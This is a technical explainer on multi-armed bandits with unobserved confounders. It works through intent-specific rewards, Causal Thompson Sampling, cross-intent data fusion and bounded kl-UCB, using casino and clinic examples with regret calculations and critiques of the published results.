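The casino has four intent-specific rewards, one for each pairing of an intent with a machine. Records of ordinary play give two of them. Someone who intends to play M1 and does so is just like any gambler who freely chose M1, so E[Y_a | X = a] = E[Y | X = a] = 0.15. Causal theorists call this property consistency. The records contain nothing about the other two rewards, because nobody in them acted against their intent.

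With two arms, the inspector's trial fills the gap. The coin sends half of the gamblers to the machine they would have picked anyway, and they win 15% of the time. For the overall rate to be 30%, the other half must win 45%. In general, the average reward of arm a splits into two groups,

E[Y | do(a)] = P(X = a) E[Y | X = a] + P(X ≠ a) E[Y_a | X ≠ a],

and solving for the last term gives

E[Y_a | X ≠ a] = (E[Y | do(a)] − P(X = a) E[Y | X = a]) / P(X ≠ a).

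For either machine this is (0.30 − 0.5 × 0.15) / 0.5 = 0.45. In the clinic example, drug A cured 40% of patients in a trial and 15% of the 26% to whom physicians gave it, so by the same formula it would have cured 49% of the rest.

The formula needs no causal graph, but the records and the trial must come from populations with the same mix of inclinations and hidden conditions. It also fails with three or more arms, because each arm's average then contains at least two unknown rates.

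An experimenter can avoid the algebra by randomising within each intent. The experimenter stops the player just before the choice, records the intended machine, and then tosses the coin. This is the inspector's trial with the player's intent also recorded. It estimates all four rates directly, and Forney and colleagues prove that it works for any number of arms.

### When intent changes the decision

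With two arms and two possible intents, there are only four fixed rules: always play the first arm, always play the second, always follow the intent, or always oppose it. The table below gives the success rate of each rule in the casino, in the clinic from earlier (where the physician's usual choice of drug is the intent), and in a second set-up that Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl call Paradoxical Switching.

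| | Casino | Paradoxical Switching | Clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the first arm (M1 or drug A) | 30% | 35% | 40% |
| Always the second arm (M2 or drug B) | 30% | 37.5% | 20% |
| Follow the intent | 15% | 27.5% | 22% |
| Oppose the intent | 45% | 45% | 38% |

In each column, the first two rates add up to the same total as the last two. This is because a player who follows the intent and one who opposes it together play both arms in every round, as the two constant players do.

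Paradoxical Switching keeps the gamblers' habits but changes the payouts. People inclined to play M1 win 40% of the time on it and would win 60% on M2. People inclined to play M2 win 15% on average and would win 30% on M1. The casino's records therefore favour M1, by 40% to 15%, while a randomised trial favours M2, by 37.5% to 35%. Gamblers would win more often by always playing the machine they are not inclined to choose than by following either recommendation.

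In the clinic, by contrast, drug A is better whichever drug the physician leans towards. When the physician leans towards A, it cures 15% of patients and drug B would cure 8%. When the physician leans towards B, the cure rates are 49% for A and 24% for B. The rule therefore prescribes A to everybody and achieves the same 40% cure rate as an ordinary bandit algorithm that has found the better drug. Although the clinic's records are badly confounded, knowing the intent does not change the decision, because intent is useful only if the best arm differs from one intent to another.

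Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee prove that the best policy based on intent is never worse than the best single arm, because a policy can always ignore the intent. They also show that the two are equally good when there is no confounding. However, their conclusion that a standard agent falls short "in almost all cases" goes too far. Drug A would still be better for both groups if every rate in the clinic moved by a percentage point or two, so cases where a standard agent does not fall short are not rare coincidences.

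### Causal Thompson Sampling

Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl modify Thompson sampling to learn the rule during play. Their algorithm, Causal Thompson Sampling, keeps a separate Beta distribution for each pair of intent and machine.

1. Before the first round, use records of other people's play to fill in the two pairings in which the machine matches the intent. The other two start from uniform distributions.
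2. In each round, observe the player's intent x.
3. Compare Q₁, the current estimate for the other machine at this intent, with Q₂, the recorded win rate of people who chose x.
4. Draw a value from each machine's distribution at this intent, and multiply the draw for the machine with the lower estimate by 1 − |Q₁ − Q₂|.
5. Play the machine with the higher result, then update its distribution at this intent.

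The algorithm departs from ordinary Thompson sampling in three ways: it conditions on intent, it starts with past data, and it handicaps the machine that currently looks worse. In the casino, Q₁, the estimated payout rate for acting against intent, settles near 0.45, and Q₂, the rate for following it, is 0.15, so the handicap shrinks each draw for the intended machine by 30%. The algorithm learns what happens to people who act against their intent by having them do so, not by using the formula for the missing rate.

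The first two changes follow from the causal analysis, but the third is a heuristic. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl support it with simulations but prove no regret bound for it, and it can fail. Suppose players win 80% of the time by following their intent and would win 90% by switching, and the records are so extensive that every draw for the intended machine is very close to 0.8. The other machine starts with an estimate of 0.5, so the algorithm multiplies its draws by 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. No draw can then exceed 0.7, so the algorithm never tries the better machine and loses 0.1 a round forever. Without the handicap, a fifth of the first draws from the uniform distribution would be above 0.8, and the algorithm would soon find the better machine. The casino experiments avoid this problem because their payouts are low.

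### How much each ingredient contributes

Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl simulated both set-ups for 1,000 rounds and repeated each simulation 1,000 times. They compared three algorithms: standard Thompson sampling, which does not use intent; Thompson sampling with intent as a context, which learns all four distributions from scratch; and Causal Thompson Sampling. These were the average cumulative regrets, measured against a player who could see both hidden variables and always played the better machine.

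| | Casino | Paradoxical Switching |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Thompson sampling | 150.47 | 83.56 |
| Thompson sampling with intent as context | 11.03 | 13.39 |
| Causal Thompson Sampling | 0.94 | 4.71 |

The first row matches the payout tables. In the casino, any play that ignores intent loses 0.15 a round. In Paradoxical Switching, a player who always chose M2 would lose 0.45 − 0.375 = 0.075 a round, or 75 in total, and each round on M1 adds a further loss of 0.025. A regret of 83.56 therefore means standard Thompson sampling played M1 in about a third of its rounds, which is unsurprising when the two arms differ by only 2.5 percentage points.

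The benchmark makes the causal methods look slightly better than they are, because in both set-ups the gambler's intent happens to be enough to identify the better machine. If M1 were better for sober gamblers with the lights off and M2 for drunk ones with the lights on, the two groups would have the same intent, so even the best policy based on intent would lose something every round compared with a player who saw everything.

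The reported standard deviations are all between 14 and 18. At a 45% win rate, luck alone would give the number of wins in 1,000 rounds a standard deviation of about 15.7, so most of this spread comes from the machines and not the algorithms. With 1,000 repetitions, each average has a standard error of about 0.5. The difference between 11.03 and 0.94 is therefore far too large to be chance, but the true average estimated as 0.94 could be anywhere from about 0 to 2.

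That difference also combines two causes, because Causal Thompson Sampling had both the records of ordinary play and the handicap, while the version with intent as context had neither. *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* says that every player began with knowledge of the recorded win rates but that only causal strategies could use it. In the paper's published NIPS reviews, one anonymous reviewer asked why the comparison method did not get the records too.

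Rawat answers the question with a new simulation of the casino that adds each component separately. Each figure is the average expected loss over 500 repetitions, which removes most of the random variation.

| | Regret after 100 rounds | Regret after 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Thompson sampling | 14.99 | 150.00 |
| Intent as context | 5.92 | 11.04 |
| Intent and handicap | 4.13 | 6.23 |
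| Intent and past records | 1.60 | 1.68 |
| Intent, past records and handicap (Causal Thompson Sampling) | 1.17 | 1.21 |
| The same, plus data from a randomised trial | 0.10 | 0.19 |

Causal Thompson Sampling gains 149 wins over the first method, and 139 of them come from using intent. Most of the rest come from the records, since adding them to the contextual method cuts its regret from 11.04 to 1.68. With the records in place, the handicap saves only another half a win, which is too little to justify the risk of locking a player out of the better machine.

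A learner loses 0.30 a round on average by following its intent, so a regret of 11.04 corresponds to about 37 such rounds, and 1.21 to about four. With the records, the learner doesn't have to discover for itself that following the intent gives a low reward. This saving is largely a one-off, whereas a learner that ignores intent loses 0.15 every round, so its regret would reach 1,500 over 10,000 rounds.

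In the last row, Rawat also gives the learner data from a randomised trial and uses the formula to calculate the missing rate. The learner then starts with good estimates of all four rates and has almost nothing left to discover.

### Is this just a contextual bandit?

The same reviewer raised the more basic objection that if the player's intent can be observed before each choice, the problem is "just" a contextual bandit, which existing algorithms solve. Another reviewer suggested the even simpler approach of relabeling the arms as "intuition" and "counter-intuition" and running ordinary Thompson sampling, which would quickly learn to pull the counter-intuition arm.

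Relabelling works in both published experiments because opposing the intent is always best there, but it doesn't work in general. In the clinic, the relabelled arms would cure 22% and 38% of patients, so the learner would end up curing 38%, when giving everyone drug A would cure 40%. A learner that treats intent as a context avoids this problem because it can represent all four fixed rules.

In their reply, which NIPS published with the reviews, the paper's three authors agreed with much of the contextual-bandit objection. They wrote that contextual algorithms can "successfully navigate" the problem if they take intent as the context, and that this was the essence of their proposal. They claimed three further contributions: a formal distinction between intended and executed actions, a sound way to use past records to give a bandit algorithm a head start, and a version of Thompson sampling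 that combines the two. In response to a complaint that the formula for the missing rate was already known, they said the novelty lay in using such quantities to guide repeated decisions.

The second and most substantial contribution concerns past records. A contextual-bandit algorithm can learn correctly from its own plays with any context it observes before choosing, but past records can mislead it. An algorithm that used the day of the week as its context and took its starting estimates from the casino's records would enter 15% for both machines on every day, although a player sent to either machine would win 30% of the time. With intent as the context, the records are correct for the two pairings in which the machine matches the intent, and contain nothing about the other two. Identifying which entries the records can fill requires a causal argument, in this case consistency.

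Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl warn in a footnote that not every variable is a legitimate context for controlling confounding. This warning matters little for a learner that uses only its own plays, but it matters a great deal once the learner adds data from people who chose for unrecorded reasons.

According to the reply, the learner also has less to record, because with two arms "the bare actions suffice". This is true of the data used in the formula, since the casino's records include only what people played and the inspector's trial data include only where the coin sent them. But to use the resulting advice, a player still has to know their own intent when choosing.

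Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee return to the objection with two arguments. First, an ordinary context is the same whether someone observes the system or intervenes in it, while an intended action exists only as the natural choice, which an intervention replaces. Second, a standard algorithm that randomises its actions discards the intent, so capturing it requires changing the experiment. Both arguments concern how to obtain the context, and neither shows that a new learning algorithm is necessary. Their own method, Ctf-UCB, runs a separate copy of the upper-confidence-bound algorithm for each intended action, as a contextual bandit would.

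For K arms, Ctf-UCB's regret relative to the best policy based on intent has a bound of order K√(T log T), because the algorithm has K² averages to learn. A standard algorithm's regret is measured only against the best single arm, and its bound is of order √(KT log T). The bound for Ctf-UCB is larger by a factor of √K, or about 1.4 for two arms. If intent turns out to be irrelevant, as one reviewer worried it might, including it gives this larger bound with no benefit. A learner that knew there was no confounding could do better than the standard algorithm, since it could use the past records to estimate each arm for every player.

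### Observing an intent without changing it

All of this depends on observing an agent's intent before the agent acts on it. The first reviewer called that assumption "quite strong". The reply in NIPS was that it is not strong in many settings, because one can "simply interrupt any reasoning agent before they execute their choice".

Interrupting a program that picks its own arms would reveal nothing new, since its inputs already include the causes of its choices. An interruption is more useful when software advises or overrides a person. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl describe physicians who, without realising why it matters, give an expensive drug to wealthier and better-nourished patients. The prescription such a physician has in mind would carry information about the patient's health that the program lacks, so a hospital could ask physicians to enter it before the program displays its recommendation.

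The timing of the question matters too, because people change their minds. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee describe someone who leans towards one arm, reconsiders, leans towards another, and so on. Only the final inclination counts as the intent. The records of ordinary play contain the arm each person finally chose, so consistency connects those records to the final inclination. If the hospital asks its physicians too early, their answers may not match the past prescriptions that the algorithm started from.

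A harder problem arises when the player knows what the data imply. *The Curse of Free-will and the Paradox of Inevitable Regret* (Pearl, 2010; also published in a journal in 2013) presents it as a puzzle about two schools. An experimenter randomly assigns 200 students to schools A and B, 100 to each, and half of the students at each school pass a state exam. Another 200 students choose their own school, again 100 at each, and all of them fail. One possible explanation is that the exam requires both mathematics and history, but school A neglects mathematics and school B neglects history, so students who choose the school that suits their strengths never work on their weaknesses.

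Suppose Joe is about to choose school A. If he goes there, he will fail like everyone else who chose it. The formula gives his chance of passing at school B as (0.5 − 0.5 × 0) / 0.5 = 100%, so he should switch. But once he decides on B, he seems to have joined the students who choose B, all of whom fail, and by the same argument he should switch back to A.

Pearl resolves the puzzle by pointing out that the students who failed had chosen without knowing the results. Joe resembled them when he first leaned towards A, so the advice to switch was sound at that point. But the data don't show how students fare when they have read the results and are choosing in response to them. Joe should therefore switch once, and the data give him no reason to switch again. If he instead dismisses the results because he thinks he is special, he remains like the others and will fail.

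The schools also show how much a learner can lose by ignoring intent. An ordinary bandit algorithm would get half of the students through the exam, while always choosing against inclination would get all of them through. The difference is 0.5 a round, compared with 0.15 in the casino. It is the largest possible with two arms and rewards between 0 and 1, and it matches the lower bound that Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee state for the worst case.

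Joe's second thoughts are a practical concern for a learner that plays repeatedly. The casino simulations assume that drunkenness and blinking always determine the intent in the same way. Suppose some gamblers learn that switching wins more often and start choosing the other machine on their own. An adviser that still tells everyone to switch would send them back to the worse machine. If half of the gamblers did this, following the advice would win 30% of the time, no better than choosing a machine at random. If all of them did, it would win 15% of the time.

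Past records make this harder to correct. Gamblers who have already reversed their choice would win 45% of the time by following their new intent, but the old records show a 15% win rate for following intent. The more old records there are, the longer Causal Thompson Sampling takes to outweigh them with new data. A designer who expects people to learn from the advice should therefore give old records less weight and keep testing what happens when people follow their intent.

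### Keeping a person in the loop

A system that uses somebody's intent cannot run without that person. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee describe this as a trade-off between autonomy and optimality, and study it in problems where each action also affects the next situation. In one example, a shop manager decides whether to restock, and hidden factors influence both the manager's decision and the reward. Whatever the stock level, taking the manager's intended action brings an expected reward of 0.1 in that step, and doing the opposite brings 0.9. To plan ahead, the system treats the current stock and the manager's intended action together as its state, and can then use standard planning methods.

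A system may also be allowed to ask for a person's intent only part of the time. For example, a self-driving car might be able to request the driver's input for at most 10% of the journey. At each step, the system decides whether to ask based on the current state, and its action can depend on the person's intent only if it asks. This restriction makes the best policy harder to compute because the constraints are no longer linear or convex. In simulations of the shop with a known model, a system with a 10% budget did only slightly better than a fully autonomous one, while a system with a 90% budget did almost as well as one that always asked.

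Every round in the casino is alike, so a system that can ask in 10% of rounds wins 0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 45% = 31.5% of the time. Each further 10% of rounds in which it can ask adds 1.5 percentage points.

Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee recommend consulting human intuition for as long as it has access to relevant information, even after the system has finished learning. Intuition can carry valuable information even when it is bad advice. The gamblers' choices are so informative because they are wrong every time. But the gamblers are useful only because the system cannot observe what influences them. If it had the casino's sensors and could observe the lights, it could learn which machine is better in each row of the payout table and win 45% of the time without asking anyone.

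## The four-machine casino: combining observed, randomised and intent-specific data

With three or more machines, the casino's records of free play and the results of a randomised trial no longer determine how players would do on machines they did not intend to use. Forney and colleagues study this problem in a casino with four machines. Their learner starts with both sets of data, then adds its own results round by round, recording which machine each player intended to use.

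### Four machines and four intents

As before, half of the gamblers are drunk, and the lights blink half the time. Sober gamblers intend to play M1 when the lights are off and M2 when they blink, while drunk gamblers intend to play M3 and M4 respectively. The casino sets these chances of winning, with the intended machine in bold.

| | Intends M1 (sober, not blinking) | Intends M2 (sober, blinking) | Intends M3 (drunk, not blinking) | Intends M4 (drunk, blinking) |
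|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plays M1 | **20%** | 30% | 50% | 60% |
| Plays M2 | 60% | **20%** | 30% | 50% |
| Plays M3 | 50% | 60% | **20%** | 30% |
| Plays M4 | 30% | 50% | 60% | **20%** |

Gamblers who choose freely win 20% of the time on every machine. When an investigator assigns machines at random, the win rate is 40% on every machine, above the legal minimum of 30%. The best policy based on intent is to play the machine after the one the gambler intends to play, going from M4 back to M1, and it wins 60% of the time. An ordinary bandit algorithm ignores intent and wins 40% of the time, so it averages 0.20 fewer wins per round than that policy.

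With four machines, avoiding the intended one leaves three to choose from. A player who picks one of those three at random wins (60 + 50 + 30) / 3 = 46.7% of the time. The learner still has to find out which of them is best for each intent.

### Counting the unknown cells

With K arms and K intents, the table has K² cells, each holding an intent-specific reward, E[Y_a | X = x]. As in the smaller casino, consistency lets us fill the K diagonal cells from the records of free play, which also give the frequency of each intent.

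The trial gives one average for each arm, which combines the cells in that arm's row:

E[Y | do(a)] = Σ_x E[Y_a | X = x] P(X = x)

This gives one linear equation per row, and no unknown cell appears in two of them, so K² − K − K = K(K − 2) cells remain free. With two arms, no cells remain free, so a learner that knows both data sets exactly has nothing to explore. Three cells remain free with three arms, eight with four arms and 80 with ten.

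With four arms, the trial gives only the average of each row of the table, but the learner has to compare machines within a column. In the row for M2, the average is 40% and the diagonal cell is 20%, so the three unknown rates must add up to 4 × 0.40 − 0.20 = 1.40. The true rates of 60%, 30% and 50% fit, but so do many others, and any one of the three could be as low as 0 or as high as 100%. If the casino swapped the 60% and the 30% in every row, the records and the trial would look the same, but the best response to each intent would be the previous machine instead of the next one.

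The two data sets do fix the average of the unknown cells at 46.7%, so the learner can calculate before its first round that switching at random does better than following the intent or sticking to any one machine.

Knox, Yamamoto and colleagues (2018), in *Design, Identification, and Sensitivity Analysis for Patient Preference Trials*, reach the same count starting from trials in which some participants choose their treatment and others receive one at random. With J treatments, estimating how people who would choose one treatment would do on another depends on J − 2 unknown quantities, so with two treatments there are none.

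Knox and colleagues therefore calculate upper and lower bounds, which are narrower for treatments that more people would choose. Suppose 70% of the casino's players intended M1 and 10% intended each of the others, and M2 still had a win rate of 40% in the trial and 20% in the records. M2's win rates among players who intended M3 or M4 would be unknown, but those two groups could shift its average by at most 20 percentage points, so its win rate among players who intended M1 would have to lie between 26% and 54%.

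### Cross-intent learning

The learner can fill the free cells with its own results, by playing a machine other than the intended one and recording the outcome under that intent. Each result also says something about the rest of the row. Forney and colleagues call this cross-intent learning. To estimate arm r at intent w, they solve the row's equation for that cell:

E[Y_r | w] = (E[Y | do(r)] − Σ_{i≠w} E[Y_r | i] P(i)) / P(w)

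For M2 among players who intend M1, the trial average is 0.40 and each intent has probability 0.25. The records give 0.20 for players who intend M2. If the learner has found rates of 0.30 and 0.50 for players who intend M3 and M4, the missing rate is

(0.40 − 0.25 × (0.20 + 0.30 + 0.50)) / 0.25 = 0.60.

For two arms, this reduces to the formula for the missing rate in the smaller casino. With four, the learner must already know two other cells in the row, and it gives up reward to find them out. Compared with their best machines, sending players to M2 loses 0.30 a round for those who intend M3 and 0.10 for those who intend M4.

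The formula is most useful for ruling out bad choices. Suppose the learner has played M2 often enough with players who intend M1 or M4 to estimate their win rates there at 60% and 50%, respectively. It can then calculate that players who intend M3 would win 30% of the time on M2, without sending any of them to that machine.

### Cross-arm learning

Forney and colleagues propose a second formula, which estimates one machine's cell from the results of another machine played under the same intent. Let N_r be the numerator of the cross-intent formula for machine r, and N_s the same quantity for another machine s. The cross-arm estimate is

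E[Y_r | w] = N_r × E[Y_s | w] / N_s.

When the quantities are exact, N_s equals P(w) × E[Y_s | w], so dividing it by E[Y_s | w] gives P(w). For players who intend M1, with M3 as the other machine, N_s is 0.40 − 0.25 × (0.60 + 0.20 + 0.30) = 0.125, and 0.125 / 0.50 = 0.25. The cross-arm formula is therefore the cross-intent formula with an estimate of P(w) in place of P(w).

The learner hardly needs such an estimate, because the formula already uses the probabilities of all the other intents, and subtracting them from 1 gives P(w). M3's win rate among these players also doesn't limit M2's, because the two rates belong to different rows with separate equations. The only independent information M3's results can add is about how common the intents are. That could help a learner with precise win rates and a poor count of intents, but a learner usually knows the intent frequencies more precisely,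 since it observes an intent in every round and a result only for the machine it plays.

The formula can also carry an error in one machine's data into the estimate for another. Suppose every figure is exact except that players who intend M1 have, by chance, won 40% of the time on M3 instead of 50%. The cross-intent estimate for M2 is still 60%, but the cross-arm estimate falls to 0.15 × 0.40 / 0.125 = 48%.

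Forney and colleagues stabilise the result by averaging the cross-arm estimates over all the other machines, giving more weight to those whose win rate at this intent is known more precisely. The intended machine gets most of the weight because large records make its rate the most precise. Here the intended machine is M1, for which N_s is only 0.05. If the learner's estimate of M1's win rate among players who intend M4 is ten percentage points too high, N_s falls to 0.025, and the estimate for M2 doubles from 60% to an impossible 120%.

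### Weighting the estimates

The learner now has up to three estimates for a cell: one from its own results in that cell, the cross-intent estimate and the cross-arm estimate. Forney and colleagues combine them by inverse-variance weighting, which weights each estimate in proportion to one divided by its variance. An estimate of 50% with variance 0.01 and another of 60% with variance 0.04 would get weights of 80% and 20%, which gives a combined estimate of 52%. This is the most precise weighted average if the estimates are unbiased, their errors are independent and their variances are correct.

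The casino only partly meets these conditions. The cross-intent and cross-arm estimates both contain N_r, so they share its errors, and the weighting counts the same evidence twice. The variances are also rough. The cross-intent estimate adds up the errors of several cells, but Forney and colleagues set its variance to the average of those cells' variances instead of their properly weighted sum.

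Suppose the records and trial are exact, and the learner's estimates of the three other cells in every row each have variance v. The cross-intent estimate then has variance 2v, because it combines the errors of two cells. Giving it a third of the weight, and the learner's own results two thirds, would reduce the variance to 2v/3, as much as 50% more plays would. With K equally common intents, the best attainable variance is (K − 2)/(K − 1) times v, so with ten arms the trial helps only as much as 12.5% more plays would.

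The published formulas instead assign the cross-intent estimate a variance of 2v/3 and the cross-arm estimate 5v/7. The learner's own results then get only 26% of the weight, and the combined estimate has a variance of at least about 1.17v. In this case the learner would do better to ignore both formulas. The method can still help when precision is uneven, as it usually is in a bandit problem because the learner plays good arms more often than bad ones. But the weighting is a heuristic, and the evidence for it comes from simulations.

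### What the simulations compared

Forney and colleagues built these estimates into Thompson sampling. Their algorithm keeps a distribution for each pair of intent and machine and starts with the records in the diagonal cells, as does Causal Thompson Sampling, the 2015 method for the two-machine casino. In each round, it combines its draw for each machine with the cross-intent and cross-arm estimates, then plays the machine with the highest combined score.

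They compared it with three other versions of Thompson sampling, which used different data.

| | Own results by intent | Records of free play | Randomised data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Thompson sampling | no | no | yes |
| Thompson sampling with intent | yes | no | no |
| The 2015 method | yes | yes | no |
| Full data fusion | yes | yes | yes |

Each simulation ran for 3,000 rounds and was repeated 1,000 times. Cumulative regret was measured against a player who knew the hidden variables. In the four-machine casino, that player's policy is the same as the best policy based on intent, because each intent corresponds to exactly one combination of drink and lights.

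Full data fusion had an average regret of 42.23 in the casino, compared with 65.04 for the 2015 method. In a second setting, a four-armed version of Paradoxical Switching, the figures were 36.91 and 64.70. One machine in that setting had the highest average payout in a randomised trial, at 50%, but was the best choice only for players who already intended to play it. The differences in regret are many times larger than their standard errors, and Forney and colleagues also report lower regret for full data fusion across a wide range of other payouts.

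These gains are small compared with the benefit of using intent at all. An algorithm that ignores intent would miss about 0.20 wins a round, or about 600 wins in the casino. The 2015 method recovers about 535 of those wins, and full data fusion recovers another 23.

The comparison also changes two things at once, since only the full method received the trial data and used the new formulas. It shows that the combination helps, but not how much each formula contributes. The algebra suggests that the gain comes from cross-intent learning. Comparing the full method with a version that leaves out the cross-arm estimate would test this.

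The regret also excludes the wins lost during the trial. Each gambler in the trial wins 40% of the time, an expected loss of 0.20 wins relative to the best policy. A saving of 23 wins would therefore offset the losses of about 114 such gamblers. For a single run of 3,000 rounds, the method makes sense when a trial already exists, but it is a poor reason to commission a large one.

### Small trials and changed populations

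Forney and colleagues assume large samples for both the records and the trial. Cross-intent learning needs large samples because it divides by the probability of the intent, which in this casino multiplies any error in the trial average by four. With 100 gamblers per machine, the trial average has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, which becomes about 20 points in the estimate for the cell. Even if the learner knew the rest of the row exactly, such a trial would provide as much information about the cell as six direct plays. Forney and colleagues don't include this error in the variance they assign to the estimate.

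If the investigator had asked the same gamblers which machine they intended to play before assigning them one, the trial would have given about 25 direct results for every cell. A UCLA dissertation, *A Framework for Empirical Counterfactuals, or For All Intents, a Purpose*, extends intent-specific decisions in this direction by proposing a way to improve randomised clinical trials.

A larger sample doesn't help if the population has changed. Suppose the investigator runs the trial on quiet mornings, when only 20% of gamblers are drunk, and correctly finds an average of 31% for M1 among them. If the learner combines this figure with intent probabilities from the usual gamblers, it calculates M1's rate for players who intend M4 as (0.31 − 0.25 × (0.20 + 0.30 + 0.50)) / 0.25 = 24%. The true rate is 60%, which makes M1 the best machine for them.

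Knox and colleagues avoid this mismatch by taking both kinds of data from one group of people. In a 2014 experiment with 3,023 American adults, they randomly decided who could choose a television programme and who had to watch an assigned one, so the two groups differed in their inclinations only by chance. They still have to assume that a programme affects a viewer in the same way whether or not the viewer chose it, and the casino calculation needs the same assumption about machines.

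They also asked everyone for a preference at the start, but did not assume the answers reliably predicted what people would choose. Someone may claim to prefer the news and then watch a cookery show. Sorting results by stated preference puts such people in the wrong group, which matters if they differ from those who answer accurately. Knox and colleagues therefore calculate how far the conclusions could shift as stated preferences become less informative about real choices.

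Park and Lee (2026), in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, note that a counterfactual can have a precise mathematical definition without being available to an experimenter. In the casino it is available only while the learner can observe people's intent, which may become harder once an algorithm makes the choices. According to *Optimal sequential decision-making with initiation regimes* (2026), people who cannot act on their own choice have little incentive to state it, or even to think about it. Its method lets people follow their natural choices up to a certain time, then hands over to an algorithm that can use the record of those choices.

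## Records of other people's choices with hidden causes: limits on each arm's reward

A hospital choosing between two drugs may have years of prescriptions and outcomes but no record of why each physician chose a drug. It can no longer ask them, so it can't sort the old records by intent, as the casino learners could. It can still try the drugs on new patients, but it has to decide how much to rely on the old records as it does.

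### Treating the records as the learner's own trials

The simplest approach is to pool the records with the learner's own results and run an upper-confidence-bound algorithm on the combined data. If no hidden cause influenced both the choices and the outcomes, pooling is correct, and a learner with enough records can identify the best arm almost from the start.

Bareinboim and colleagues tested pooling on a version of the clinic in which drug A cures 40% of patients and drug B cures 30%. Physicians give drug A only to old patients, who never recover. Of 5,000 past patients, about 1,000 took A and none recovered, while 37.5% of the other 4,000 recovered on B. In the simulation, pooling biased the learner towards B for essentially all of the 10,000 rounds, and the learner did much worse than one that ignored the records.

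The learner gets stuck because it never collects the results that would correct the records. Recorded results shrink the confidence radius just as the learner's own plays do. With 1,000 recorded failures, drug A's confidence bound is only about 0.14 in round 10,000, while drug B's stays above 0.30. Drug A's bound would not reach 0.30 until the clinic had treated more than 10^19 patients.

Zhang and Bareinboim (2017) call this negative transfer in *Transfer Learning in Multi-Armed Bandits*. In one of their examples, both arms have a 90% success rate in the records, but when a learner plays them, one succeeds 82% of the time and the other 18%. The records would look the same if both arms really did succeed 90% of the time.

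### Limits that need no assumptions about the hidden causes

The records still restrict what each arm's average reward can be. As in the two-machine casino, that average is the sum of P(x) E[Y | x], from people who chose arm x, and (1 − P(x)) E[Y_x | X ≠ x], from everyone else. Without a randomised trial, the learner can't calculate the expectation in the second term, but if rewards lie between 0 and 1, so does this expectation. Setting it first to 0 and then to 1 gives

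P(x) E[Y | x] ≤ E[Y | do(x)] ≤ P(x) E[Y | x] + 1 − P(x).

Bareinboim and colleagues call these the natural bounds and credit them to Robins (1989) and Manski (1990).

Suppose physicians at another clinic gave drug A to 40% of their patients, of whom 60% recovered, and drug B to the rest, of whom 20% recovered.

| | Share of patients | Recorded recovery rate | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
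| Drug A | 40% | 60% | 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 | 0.24 + 0.6 = 0.84 |
| Drug B | 60% | 20% | 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 | 0.12 + 0.4 = 0.52 |

Each interval has a width of 1 − P(x), however many records the clinic has. For K arms the widths add up to K − 1, so with ten arms the intervals cover, on average, 90% of the range from 0 to 1. Without further assumptions, no narrower interval is guaranteed to contain the arm's true mean reward, because the records would be the same whether drug A would have cured all of the patients who took B or none of them.

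Zhang and Bareinboim derive the same limits with linear programming, for two arms and rewards of 0 or 1. A patient can respond in four ways: recover on both drugs, on neither, only on A, or only on B. Combining these with the drug each patient took gives eight groups of unknown size. The records give four totals. For example, the patients who took A and recovered are those who would recover on both drugs plus those who would recover only on A. The limits are the highest and lowest recovery rates that fit these totals. The method also works with other kinds of data, such as an instrument, which can narrow the intervals.

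### Why the limits never rule out an arm

The learner can never use these limits to discard drug B immediately, because that would require B's upper limit to be below A's lower limit. B's upper limit is P(B) E[Y | B] + 1 − P(B), which is at least 1 − P(B). That is at least P(A), because no one who chose A also chose B. A's lower limit is P(A) E[Y | A], which is at most P(A). So B's upper limit is never below A's lower limit, whatever the records contain and however many arms there are. In the example, B's upper limit is 0.52, P(A) is 0.40 and A's lower limit is 0.24.

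If the clinic had to choose one drug without any trials, it could still use the limits to minimize its worst-case loss. Choosing A would lose at most 0.52 − 0.24 = 0.28 per patient, and choosing B at most 0.84 − 0.12 = 0.72.

### Capping a confidence bound

The limits are more useful once the learner starts to play. Suppose drug A cures 70% of patients and drug B cures 40%. An ordinary upper-confidence-bound algorithm keeps returning to B, because B's confidence bound slowly rises while B isn't played. But the records show that B can't cure more than 52%, so the learner can cap B's bound at 0.52 without knowing A's cure rate in advance. The learner then won't play B as long as A's bound stays above 0.52, which it almost always does if A cures 70%.

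Zhang and Bareinboim's algorithm, B-kl-UCB, builds on a refinement of UCB1 called kl-UCB. In place of the square-root radius, kl-UCB uses a measure of how easily data can distinguish a success rate of p from one of q:

KL(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The algorithm takes a lower and an upper limit for each arm and works as follows.

1. Discard any arm whose upper limit is below another arm's lower limit.
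2. Play each remaining arm once.
3. In round t, for an arm with average reward p after n plays, find the highest q for which n × KL(p, q) is at most log t + 3 log log t. This is the arm's confidence bound.
4. Lower the bound to the arm's upper limit if it is above that limit.
5. Play the arm with the highest bound, and go back to step 3.

Step 1 removes no arms under the limits derived above, but it can when other data give narrower intervals. If drug B has cured four of ten patients by round 100, step 3 gives it a bound of 0.93 and step 4 lowers this to 0.52.

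Zhang and Bareinboim prove the following limits on how often the algorithm plays a suboptimal arm x in T rounds, where μ_max is the mean reward of the best arm.

| Upper limit of arm x | Expected number of plays |
|---|---|
| Below another arm's lower limit | 0 |
| Below μ_max, but not low enough to discard x | At most 4 + 4e log log T |
| At or above μ_max | At most log T / KL(μ(x), μ_max), plus a term of order log log T |

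Multiplying the number of plays by the gap μ_max − μ(x) gives the arm's contribution to cumulative regret against the best single arm.

The middle row holds because, after the compulsory first play of x, the learner plays x only when x's bound is at least as high as the best arm's. The cap keeps x's bound below μ_max, so in those rounds the best arm's bound must be below its own mean, μ_max. The best arm's cap can't cause this, because it is at least μ_max. A known property of kl-UCB limits the expected number of such rounds to 3 + 4e log log T, and the first play of x adds one.

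For the two drugs and 10,000 patients, this guarantees at most about 28 plays of drug B, compared with about 48 from the main term for ordinary kl-UCB. With 100 million patients, the figures are 36 and 96.

If drug A cured only 50% of patients, a cap of 0.52 on drug B's cure rate would not rule out that B was slightly better. Zhang and Bareinboim prove that any algorithm that performs reasonably on every problem must then explore, and in the long run must play x at least about log T / KL(μ(x), μ_max) times.

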